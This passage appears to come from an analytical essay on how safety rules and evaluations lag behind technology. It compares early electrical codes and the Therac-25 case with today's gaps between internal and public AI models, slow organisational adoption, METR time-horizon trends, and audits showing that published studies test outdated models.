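| 1929 | 78.4% | Further revisions, including the 13th edition (1920) |

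The national code therefore arrived when motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery, about 21 years before they drove half. That is a good record, but the code was slower to follow electric lighting, which had caused most of the early concern and had already been in use, and causing fires, for at least 16 years.

Safety rules for workers came later than rules for buildings. The Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, published its rules for people working on or near electrical equipment in August 1914. It added rules for power stations, outdoor lines and the wiring of buildings in April 1915, as a preliminary version for criticism. By then electric motors supplied somewhere between a quarter and a half of factory capacity. Rules for buildings probably came first because insurers had to pay when a factory burned down, whereas an injured worker often bore much of the cost of the injury.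 One group of insurers at the 1896 conference covered about $700 million of property.

Safety sometimes made electricity more attractive. Factories with group drive no longer needed belt holes between floors, and Devine reports that many manufacturers then paid lower fire insurance premiums. This gave owners a financial reason to adopt electricity and to install it well. It worked because a third party, the insurer, could inspect the building, estimate the risk and charge for it.

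### The Therac-25 and rules for medical software

Computing has no single equivalent of the electrical code, because software can fail in so many ways. One well-documented failure involved the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died as a result.

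Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation of the Therac-25 accidents in 1993. One fault they describe appeared only when an operator corrected an entry on the screen very quickly, as operators learned to do with practice. The older Therac-20 had a similar software fault, but separate hardware stopped the beam if something was wrong. The Therac-25's designers left out much of that hardware and relied on the software. When hospitals reported injuries, the manufacturer at first replied that an overdose was impossible, much as Edison had told the insurers that his lights could not cause a fire.

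Within weeks of the last accident, the FDA recommended that hospitals stop routine use of the machine. Standing rules took longer. In 1990 Congress gave the FDA the power to regulate how manufacturers design medical devices, and required hospitals to report deaths that a device may have caused. The FDA's design rules, which include checks on software, took effect in June 1997. An international standard for developing medical software followed in 2006.

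The 1997 rules came ten years after the last accident and 26 years after Jovanovic and Rousseau's start date for computing. The electrical code came three years after their start date for electricity. Over a third of American households owned a computer by 1997. Household ownership is a poor measure of how much hospitals depended on software, but it suggests that the rules arrived well after computers had stopped being rare.

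One case from each technology cannot show that software rules are always late, and aviation software might compare more favorably. But there is a plausible explanation for the difference between these two cases. Fires damaged buildings and led to insurance claims, so insurers soon knew they had a problem. The Therac-25 usually worked, its faults were hard to reproduce, and each hospital knew only about its own patients, so outsiders had trouble seeing that several accidents in different cities had a common cause.

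### Limits of the comparison with AI

The figures for different technologies measure different things, so they can't be put on one chart to see which technology is ahead. Those for factory electricity are shares of horsepower, and those for computers in industry are shares of the value of all equipment and buildings. The household figures count homes with a connection or a machine, and the international figures are estimates of when a technology reached a country. Some AI surveys record only whether a firm uses AI at all.

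Horsepower figures can overstate how much of the work electric motors did. A motor that drives one machine must handle that machine's heaviest load, while a motor that drives a group needs only enough power for the group's average load plus a margin. Individual motors together therefore often had five to seven times the capacity of the group motor they replaced. Suppose a factory gets 100 horsepower from steam and 100 from a group motor. If the owner replaces the group motor with individual ones that total 500 horsepower, the motors' share of horsepower rises from 50% to 83%, although the machines do the same work. Motors probably did not do half of the actual work until somewhat after 1918.

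The figures also don't show how many owners had redesigned their factories, which is where most of the benefit came from. Devine notes that nobody collected comprehensive data even on which drive systems factories used, so he inferred the timing from engineering journals and textbooks, the design of machine tools and the growth of the power companies. Surveys that count a firm as an AI user without recording what has changed in its work have the same problem.

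The national electrical code was early only because factories adopted motors slowly. It came 16 years after the first insurers' rules, while motors took about 37 years from that same starting point to reach half of factory capacity. If motors had taken ten years, the same committees working at the same speed would have finished the code six years after motors reached that level. This supports the idea that slow adoption gives institutions time. But it gives no reason to expect early rules for AI unless AI spreads about as slowly as factory motors did, and the international figures suggest that newer technologies tend to spread faster.

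Electricity was also easier to inspect than AI. The 1897 code required the wires in a power station to be in plain sight or readily accessible, and every generator had to carry a plate showing its maker's name and voltage, so an inspector could check these things by looking. Inspectors can't see a model's dangerous abilities by looking at it, and outsiders may not even know that an internal model exists.

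The most important difference from AI is that motors did not gain new abilities every few months. They became cheaper and better between 1897 and 1920, but they kept doing the same job, and their main dangers were still fire and electric shock. The 1897 code includes a table of how much current each thickness of copper wire may carry, and the behavior of copper wire did not change from year to year. Insurers could therefore build on what they had learned from earlier fires.

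Even so, the committee had to keep revising the code. The 1920 edition was the 13th, and its changes included renaming the rule on wireless telegraphs to cover radio, according to *The 1920 National Electrical Code* (2019), an article from NEMA, the electrical manufacturers' association. A new edition about every 23 months was quick enough for wires and motors. Anthropic released at least four models between early February and late September 2026. At that pace, about nine new models would appear between editions, and some might be able to do things that nobody had thought of when the committee last met.

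## How large the gap is now

Counting releases doesn't show how far an outsider is behind the frontier, because nine new models in 23 months could be small or large improvements. Anthropic's internal models were probably two to four months ahead of its public ones, on average, between February and September 2026. The adoption lag is harder to estimate because it can range from a few minutes for someone who tries a new chatbot to several years for a firm that has to redesign its work.

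### Anthropic's internal and public models

The best evidence on how far public models lag behind internal ones is a chart in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. It plots the company's internal and public models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton calculated the daily difference between the best internal and best public model from late February 2026, when staff got an early Mythos Preview, to late September. The difference averaged about 5 points. Allowing for the weeks when Fable 5 was switched off raises the average to 5.4, and another way of counting lowers it to 4.5.

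METR dated each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. If a smaller team had a model earlier, the real lag was longer than the chart shows.

On the public index, Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, at 142.7 and o3, released four months later, at 147.1. Five points would be slightly more than the difference between the two. The scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5.

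This comparison is only approximate, because Anthropic's index also includes internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off a plot, because Anthropic didn't publish the scores in any other form. The evaluations in the index also change. Anthropic used 11 for Opus 4.8, down from 25, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that all the earlier scores moved slightly.

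It is therefore safer to divide the 5 points by the speed of Anthropic's own index:

lag in months = 12 × 5 / (points gained per year).

The size of the gap depends on which rate of AI progress one uses. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts Anthropic's pace before its recent speedup at 15.5 points a year. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimates that growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

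| Assumed pace | Points a year | What 5 points is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Public index since September 2024 | 14 | 4.3 months |
| Anthropic's index before the speedup | 15.5 | 3.9 months |
| The same, 1.4 times faster | 21.7 | 2.8 months |
| The same, 1.9 times faster | 29.5 | 2.0 months |
| The same, 2.8 times faster | 43.4 | 1.4 months |

The first two rows nearly agree, but that doesn't prove the two scales match, since one describes the whole industry's frontier and the other only Anthropic's. Brinton's gap dates from 2026, after the speedup, so the faster rows are more relevant, and two to three months looks like the best estimate. Anthropic would have needed four months to gain 5 points at its old pace.

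The release dates offer a rough check. The public waited 105 days for a model comparable to Mythos Preview. If every model had taken that long to come out, and Anthropic was gaining 29.5 points a year, the average gap would have been about 8.5 points, but Brinton found 5. Either Anthropic released its later models sooner, or its pace in those months was below METR's central estimate. With so few models, it is hard to tell which.

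### What outsiders cannot see

Brinton's figure covers one company for seven months, and outsiders could calculate it only because METR had unusual access. Until METR published, outsiders also had a misleading picture of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that progress was steady apart from a single jump at Mythos Preview. Including the recent internal models makes that conclusion much harder to defend and raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The lag therefore also delays outsiders in learning how fast they are falling behind.

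Published summaries can also be vague. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording would have fit a speedup of 1.3 equally well.

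An index of capability also doesn't measure how much more a developer's staff get from their models than customers do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to estimate this from the overall doubling of progress. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so for AI to double the total, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speedup in methods, or 4 to 9 times. The easy ideas also run out sooner, and Cotra's final guess is about 10 times.

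Anthropic's staff have informally estimated their own speedup from internal models at about 12. Both numbers are uncertain, and people are not very good at judging how much a tool helps them. But if the numbers are even half right, 5 index points greatly understate the gap between Anthropic and a customer who uses Claude a few times a week.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. These measurements would help answer Cotra's question, but they would not reveal the internal-to-public lag, because none compares a company's best internal model with its best public one. To track that lag, someone would have to keep METR's chart up to date.

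### Trying AI, using it regularly and reorganising work

Surveys of adoption seem to contradict each other, mostly because they measure different things. A person can try a chatbot in a minute, but making it a weekly habit takes longer, and an employer may need years to redesign jobs around it.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, reports a survey that asked Americans about several levels of use. In late 2024, nearly 40% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Among those with jobs, 23% had used it for work at least once in the previous week, and 9% used it every working day. A journalist could truthfully report any of these three figures as "AI adoption".

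Bick and colleagues also compared the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. People took up generative AI at work about as fast as the PC. When home use is included, it spread faster than either the PC or the internet. This fits the long-run trend of new technologies arriving more quickly. But the comparison counts everyone who uses a technology at all, so it doesn't show that offices are reorganising faster than they did for the PC.

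Surveys of firms differ even more. The US Census Bureau's business survey used to ask whether a firm had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In early 2024 about 5% said yes. Stanford University's AI Index, citing a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reported that 78% of organisations used AI that year. McKinsey counts an organisation if it uses AI in any business function, and large companies are heavily represented among its respondents. The Census Bureau samples firms of every size, and most American firms are very small. A plumbing company whose owner drafts letters with ChatGPT could truthfully answer yes to McKinsey but no to the Census Bureau, because the owner doesn't use AI to do the plumbing.

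In late 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use to cover any business function, and the share of firms answering yes rose from about a tenth to about a sixth. Only weeks separated the two versions, so few of the additional firms can have started using AI in between.

These figures are one to two years old, and use has grown since, so they are a better guide to how the questions work than to today's levels. They still allow a rough estimate of the lag. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Bick and colleagues found that fewer than half of working-age Americans used generative AI in late 2024 and more than half did by August 2025. The typical working-age American therefore took roughly two to two and three-quarter years to start using it. About nine in ten workers still did not use it daily at work two years after ChatGPT's release.

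Even this measures when people took up generative AI in general, and the abilities that matter most for safety are newer. An office with a ChatGPT subscription may get a new model on the day it comes out, but if the staff keep asking for the same summaries and emails, they have not yet adopted the model's new abilities.

### Differences between firms with the same models

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026, ranks the company's business customers each month by output tokens per active user, which measures how much text and code the models produce for each person who uses them. In June, firms in the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as typical firms, which OpenAI defines as those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The ratio had been 2.6 in January. In June it was highest in information and technology, at 11.7, and lowest in manufacturing, at 5.3.

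Since all these firms can buy the same models, the ratio reflects differences in the capability overhang more than differences in access. The ratio more than tripled in five months. Over the past year, use at typical firms grew only 1.9 to 2.8 times, depending on the industry. OpenAI suggests that many typical firms still treat AI as a simple chat assistant.

However, tokens are a weak measure of what a firm gets from AI. OpenAI acknowledges that a short answer can be very valuable and a long one nearly useless. Agents make token counts even harder to compare, because they work through many steps and produce far more text per task than a chatbot does. By June, OpenAI's agent, Codex, accounted for 64% of business customers' output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT combined. OpenAI says this figure reflects both how often people use Codex and how much it writes each time. A firm that used Codex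 instead of ChatGPT to write a report could multiply its token count and get much the same report.

The ranking method also creates some of the gap. Firms are sorted by token use and then compared on token use, so the top group is always ahead. OpenAI sorts them again every month, so the leaders in June may not be the leaders in January. Because the measure counts only active users, a company with five programmers who use the program heavily and a thousand colleagues who never open it could rank near the top.

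The figures on plugins and skills come closer to measuring reorganised work. Plugins connect an agent to a company's data and tools, while skills are instructions that staff can reuse. In a given week, 21% of active users at the top firms use plugins and 19% use skills, compared with 9% and 3% at typical firms. Among OpenAI's own employees, 95% use plugins. Connecting an agent to the customer database doesn't necessarily change how a sales team works, but a team that had reorganised around agents would probably have connected them to its data or tools. If so, most people at the typical firm have not reorganised their work around agents, even though these firms already pay for OpenAI's business products.

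The lag is probably also longer for smaller and poorer institutions, such as a small town's water utility. Among the American public companies in OpenAI's companion study, those that had adopted its business products held more assets, employed more people and did more research than those that hadn't.

### Converting a delay into doublings

To compare a two-month lag with a two-year one in terms of capability, one can use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. For a delay of t months, the number of doublings d and the growth in the time horizon are

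d = t / 3.6, growth = 2^d.

METR (2026) had earlier measured a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. The last column below applies that older pace to the same delays.

| Delay | Example | Doublings at the current pace | Growth in time horizon | Growth at the older pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's voluntary wait | 0.13 | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| 90 days | Longest initial wait in Amodei's proposed law | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
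| 105 days | From staff use of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5 | 0.96 | 1.9 times | 1.45 times |
| 18 months | An organisation that adopts slowly | 5 | 32 times | 7 times |

The 18 months is an illustration, but a hospital or government department could easily spend that long choosing a supplier, testing the product, signing a contract and training staff.

The best public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks with checkable answers. Going back five doublings gives about 50 minutes. So an organisation that wrote its AI rules 18 months ago may have written them for an assistant that could handle jobs of less than an hour, and may now be applying them to one that can handle jobs of more than three working days.

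### Why a 32-fold longer task is not 32 times the danger

The factor of 32 describes one measurement, and it is sensitive to small errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but over 18 months a 10% error would turn 32 into anything from 23 to 47. The horizons themselves are less certain. If METR's human times are off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too high or too low. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the doubling time might change as well.

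The trend also covers the work that AI developers find easiest to train models on. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth showed no acceleration, though it had too little early data to rule one out. METR's update included some tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who knows only last year's models may be far out of date about AI's programming but only a little out of date about its judgement.

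Ordinary work is messier than benchmark tasks, even in software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

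This is probably the best evidence that the figure of 32 overstates what a slow adopter is missing, though the comparison has weaknesses. Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, which may not predict METR's measure well. Some of the tasks staff give a model may also be impossible for anyone, which would make the real-work horizons look too short. Naam discusses this second objection.

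*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra warmth. This is a problem for any claim that capability has multiplied. At 14 points a year, the public ECI would rise by 21 points in 18 months. A 32-fold increase describes the same models over the same period but sounds far larger. A hospital cannot use either number to work out how much more careful it needs to be.

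Danger may not grow smoothly, and over a given period it could rise by more or less than the horizon, because it depends on particular abilities, on safeguards and on who has access. A model that can carry out most of a cyberattack but gets stuck near the end is of limited use to an amateur, and a further modest improvement may let it finish. The sudden success of OpenAI's models on the Zero Energy network may be an example. At other times the horizon could double without giving an attacker anything new.

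Misunderstanding doesn't grow in proportion to the horizon either. A manager has many separate beliefs about AI, such as whether it invents references or asks before deleting a file. Some will still be right after the horizon has doubled five times, and others will have been wrong from the start. The belief most likely to go out of date is about how large a job one can safely hand over, and mistakes about that can be serious.

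### Whether the gap is growing

Nobody has shown that the lag between internal and public models is getting longer in months. Brinton's 5-point figure is an average over seven months, so it can't be used to identify a trend, and there is no similar figure for 2024 or 2025. The lag could lengthen soon if companies start keeping their strongest models for internal use, as some of their employees have discussed.

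The gap in capability has very likely grown, because AI now makes more progress in the same number of days. At Anthropic's old pace, a 105-day lag amounted to about 4.5 points on its index, compared with about 8.5 points at the pace METR estimates.

Whether the gap keeps growing depends on what caused the speedup. METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If better models keep making research faster, institutions that stay the same number of months behind will keep falling further behind in capability. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then continued in a fairly straight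 line. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If this explanation is right, the gap widened once and should now hold steady.

The public data fit nostalgebraist's explanation quite well. METR saw far more data than the public has, but Anthropic redacted its reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can't weigh the two accounts properly. Another year of scores would help distinguish them, since a one-off improvement should produce a straight line and a self-reinforcing one should produce a curve that keeps getting steeper.

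People have started using AI at least as quickly as they took up the PC, so the adoption lag for first use is short by historical standards. But the lag in reorganising work around AI shows no sign of closing at typical firms, and by OpenAI's imperfect measure, the gap between those firms and the heaviest users is widening.

An organisation can adopt new capabilities somewhat faster than before and still fall further behind the frontier. The doubling time on METR's tasks has dropped from 196 days to about 110, so an organisation that used to take 18 months to adopt a new capability would now have to do it in ten to stay the same number of doublings behind.

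## Whether tests of older models tell us about newer ones

Organisations often rely on published research to decide what AI can safely do, but two audits from 2026 found that the typical study tests a model well behind the best one available, and that the gap is growing. Neither team reran any of the old tests, so the audits don't show how many conclusions are now wrong. Some kinds of conclusion are much more likely than others to hold for newer models.

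### How far behind the tested models are

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers about language models and found 112,303 records dated between January 2022 and April 2026. They used a language model to pick out, from the titles and abstracts, 18,574 papers that tested a named model on practical work in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. For each paper, they compared the ECI score of the strongest model tested with that of the best model the public could use at the time of the test.

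They could calculate this gap for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 points. The best public models were gaining about 12.5 points a year over this period, so the median paper tested a model about ten months behind the frontier. The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year, because the models researchers tested were improving only about two thirds as fast as the best public models.

The gap varies widely around the median. About 17% of papers tested the best model available, while 995 of the 12,643 papers from 2025 and early 2026 apparently tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Some of those 995 may have tested newer models, because most of them give only the name "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5. Where the full text named the actual model, this rule overstated the gap in 119 of 189 papers and never understated it. A rule that takes the date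 of the test into account lowers the overall median to 9.01, though it sometimes assumes a newer model than the researchers used.

### What the missing test dates do to the figure

A more serious problem is that only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the auditors could search give the date of the test. For the rest, the auditors assumed that researchers ran the test 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

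Suppose a team tests the best available model in January 2025 and publishes the following January. The true gap is zero, but the audit assumes the test took place in July, 180 days before publication. Better models had come out by then, so the audit records a gap of perhaps six points. The headline figure is too high if researchers usually test more than 180 days before publication, and too low if they usually test closer to publication.

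Gringras and Salahshoor tried several other delays:

| Assumed time between test and publication | Median gap, in ECI points | Growth of the gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days (headline figure) | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

For the 746 papers that state a usable date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap is only 3.52 points, or a little over three months of progress. This is close to the figure for a 365-day delay, so perhaps most tests happen about a year before publication. But papers that state their dates may come from more careful researchers, who choose better models. They also come from a different mix of fields, since 28% of medical papers give a date and only 5% of coding papers do. The audit can't separate these explanations. It has much stronger evidence that a gap exists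 and is growing than that the gap is 10 points.

The top row of the table is probably the most useful for readers of the research. It treats the publication date as the test date, so its gap of about 15 points, or 14 months of progress, measures how far the tested model was behind the frontier when the paper came out. A smaller gap on the day of the test would mean that researchers chose better models and journals took longer to publish the results. Accounting for this is fairer to the researchers, but it doesn't make the published results more current for the reader. Including internal models, which the audit leaves out, would make the gap larger.

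### Cheaper versions and unreported settings

Age is only one reason a tested model may be weaker than the frontier. Developers usually sell cheaper versions alongside their best models, and researchers on a budget often use them. In 4,014 papers, a stronger model from the same family was already available and had come out within 90 days of the one tested. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points.

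That figure is fragile. It covers only papers where a stronger related model existed, so it could not have been zero or negative. Nearly two thirds of the pairs compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, and correcting GPT-4's release date by one day lowers the median to 8.54. On another capability index, from the company Artificial Analysis, the median difference is zero. Researchers do lose something by testing cheap versions, but the audit doesn't establish how much.

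Researchers can also test a strong model with settings that limit its performance. Many models can reason at length before answering, use tools such as a web browser, or work inside scaffolding, which is software that guides a model through a long task. Among full papers that tested a model capable of reasoning, 21.2% reported whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Only 5.6% of those with a tool-capable model reported whether it had tools, and about 1% reported every setting that applied. When a setting isn't reported, readers can't tell whether it limited the model.

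Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small losses could add up. If nine settings each retain 90% of a model's performance, the share left is

0.9^9 ≈ 0.39,

or 39%. With 95% retained at each step, it would be 63%.

Multiplying the losses assumes that they are independent, meaning that each poor setting removes the same share of the remaining performance regardless of the others, but real settings interact. A model that cannot open files will fail to repair a program however long it reasons, so switching off its reasoning as well does no further damage. If only the worst of the nine settings mattered, 90% of the performance would be left. Settings could also worsen each other's effects and leave less than 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor themselves call independence a simplification.

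They also try the calculation on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults. Claude Opus 4.6's best score was 80.8%, which the calculation lowers to 9.9% in nine steps. But only three steps use direct measurements on that test, and each of those three also switches to an older model. The example therefore can't show how much of the fall is due to settings.

### Why medical trials test old models

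Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured how old models were when studies of them were published, not how capable they were. They mapped 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, the main index of medical research. For each study that named a model in its title or abstract, they counted the quarters between the release of the newest model family named and the study's publication. The mean rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

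Part of this rise was unavoidable. If researchers had kept studying one model that never received an update, the lag would have grown by a full quarter every quarter. To allow for this, Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated what would have happened if researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023. Some of those families were still receiving updates, so the lag in this imaginary case grows by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reaches 10.92 by mid-2026. The real lag grew by 0.329. The share of the ageing that researchers avoided by moving to newer models is therefore

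1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56%.

To keep the lag constant, they would have had to avoid all of it.

The lag was especially long in randomised trials, which provide the strongest evidence about whether a treatment or tool works. There were only 84 trials, and the median one tested a model released 21 months before publication. For preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, the median lag was three months.

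Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in trials mostly to the choice of model rather than to how long trials take. They found that 62% of trials tested a discontinued family, meaning one that had received no new release since the end of 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving releases, trials were about as far behind as other kinds of study, with a difference of 0.02 quarters. So trial researchers could apparently keep up by picking a current model.

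This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The comparison rests on only 22 trials, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge. A bigger problem is that they date each model family by its newest release before publication, whichever version the trial used, so their measure could hardly detect a slow trial of a current family. A trial that began with the original GPT-4 in 2023 and took two years counts as though it had tested the latest GPT-4.

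A trial may also end up in the discontinued group because it took a long time. GPT-3.5 was a reasonable choice for a team in early 2023, but by 2025 the team's trial would count as a study of a discontinued family. Both causes probably contribute. To separate them, someone would need to find out when each team settled on its model and what other models were available then.

Good evidence is scarcest where mistakes could be most serious. Of 678 records on AI agents in medicine, only seven described studies with a randomised, controlled or other prospective design. For studies that dealt with safety guardrails, the share was 0.7%.

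### When an old result still holds

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general, although the researchers tested particular models. A doctor who reads that language models fail at diagnosis can't tell from that sentence that the study used a cheap model from two years ago. Whether the conclusion still holds for newer models depends partly on whether it is about what a model can do, how often it fails or how people work with it.

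Evidence that a model can do something dangerous stays useful for longer than evidence that it can't. If a model could break into a certain kind of computer system in 2024, its successors almost certainly can too, unless the developer has removed or blocked the ability. But a 2024 model's failure to break in is very little evidence about what today's models can do. In the SWE-bench example, the score rose from about 34% to 80.8% over the three measured steps from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. A reader in 2024 might reasonably have concluded that AI couldn't be trusted to fix most software faults, and would have been wrong within two years. Models went from failure to success even more suddenly on the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network.

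Gringras and Salahshoor compared papers with negative conclusions to papers with positive ones and found no clear difference in how old the tested models were.

A series of results from the same test can be informative even after each result is out of date. METR repeats its tasks on successive models, which lets forecasters extend the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes doing this in January 2026, when the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. By November, METR's estimate for the best public models had reached 27 hours, though it used newer and harder tasks, so that figure isn't strictly comparable with her forecast. Still, the trend was a far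 better guide to late 2026 than the horizon of January's best model, which was about five hours.

Trends can also mislead if the scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes progress over the easier range weaker evidence about later progress than it appears from the raw numbers.

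Failure rates transfer worst of all. Suppose a hospital runs a model 300 times and sees no serious error. It can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would get through 300 runs cleanly only about 5% of the time:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

When the developer replaces the model, the count of mistakes has to start again from zero. The new model may well make fewer mistakes on the same tasks, but nobody can be sure without testing it, and staff may start giving it harder tasks. Knowledge of how models fail does carry over. If an old model invented references, it makes sense to check whether the new one does.

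Studies of people working with AI fall somewhere in between, since people's habits don't change on the day of a release. Imagine a trial in which doctors make diagnoses with a model's help. Let a be the share of cases in which the model is right, s the share of its right answers that doctors accept, and c the share of its wrong answers that they correct. The share of patients who get the right diagnosis is

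a × s + (1 − a) × c.

If the model is right 80% of the time, and doctors accept 95% of its right answers and correct 40% of its wrong ones, 84% of patients get the right diagnosis. If a new model is right 95% of the time and the doctors behave as before, about 92% of patients should get the right diagnosis. The hospital can work this out from a quick test of the new model, without running another trial.

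But doctors may check a better model less carefully. If they correct only 10% of its mistakes, the overall result barely changes, at 91%, but the share of patients harmed by an uncaught mistake is 4.5% instead of 3%. So an old trial may predict average performance with a new model quite well but predict uncaught mistakes poorly.

### Why the newest models are hard to test

Testing the newest models isn't enough to solve these problems, because those models are the hardest to measure. For example, most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expansion from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

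Within weeks, the larger set was nearly too easy as well. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate depends mostly on tasks that the model completes about half the time, and there are very few of those when the model succeeds at nearly everything. Cotra adds that METR often had to guess how long the longest tasks would take a person, because nobody had been timed doing them.

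Because so few tasks are informative, the results depend heavily on how analysts process the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. METR also estimates how long tasks take people from successful attempts only. When ErnestScribbler took people's failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

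METR responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. By November, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The models still do worse on work that calls for judgement, but Newsroom America explains that success at something like choosing a new research direction can be hard to define or slow to confirm. Experts have to mark such work, which takes time and leaves room for disagreement. Evaluators are therefore running out of tasks that are difficult for the best models and easy to mark.

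New tasks are also expensive. A LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, considers a set of 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing them. Cost rises in proportion to task length. At the pace METR reported in November, horizons grow about eightfold in eleven months, so a set that was equally challenging for the models of late 2027 could cost eight million dollars.

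No evaluator can do that for every release. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results, warns that limited capacity may delay measurements for some time after a release, and that METR may skip some models. Readers therefore have only rough numbers for the models that matter most, though they have fairly precise ones for models that few people still use.

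### Reporting exactly what was tested

The easiest improvement is for researchers to say what they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, and think journals should reject papers without review if they omit any of three core items, which most authors could cover in two sentences: the exact model version, whether the paper's claims are about the frontier or a cheaper tier, and whether reasoning was on.

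The full list includes the test date, but the date isn't one of the three, which is odd given how much the audit's headline finding depends on it. A separate specification for the same checklist does make the date a ground for rejection, and Gringras and Salahshoor say they haven't yet reconciled the two.

Checklists work only if journals enforce them. CONSORT-AI, a guideline for clinical trials, already calls for researchers to state the version of the algorithm. Yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found details that could identify the version in only half of the randomised trials that named a model. They searched only titles and abstracts, so the full papers probably include these details more often. In an earlier audit of 159 papers in leading medical journals, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, 96.9% gave the model version, but fewer than half gave the exact prompt and only 6.3% stated whether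 the model could search the web. Journals can evidently get authors to name the model, but getting them to report its settings looks harder.

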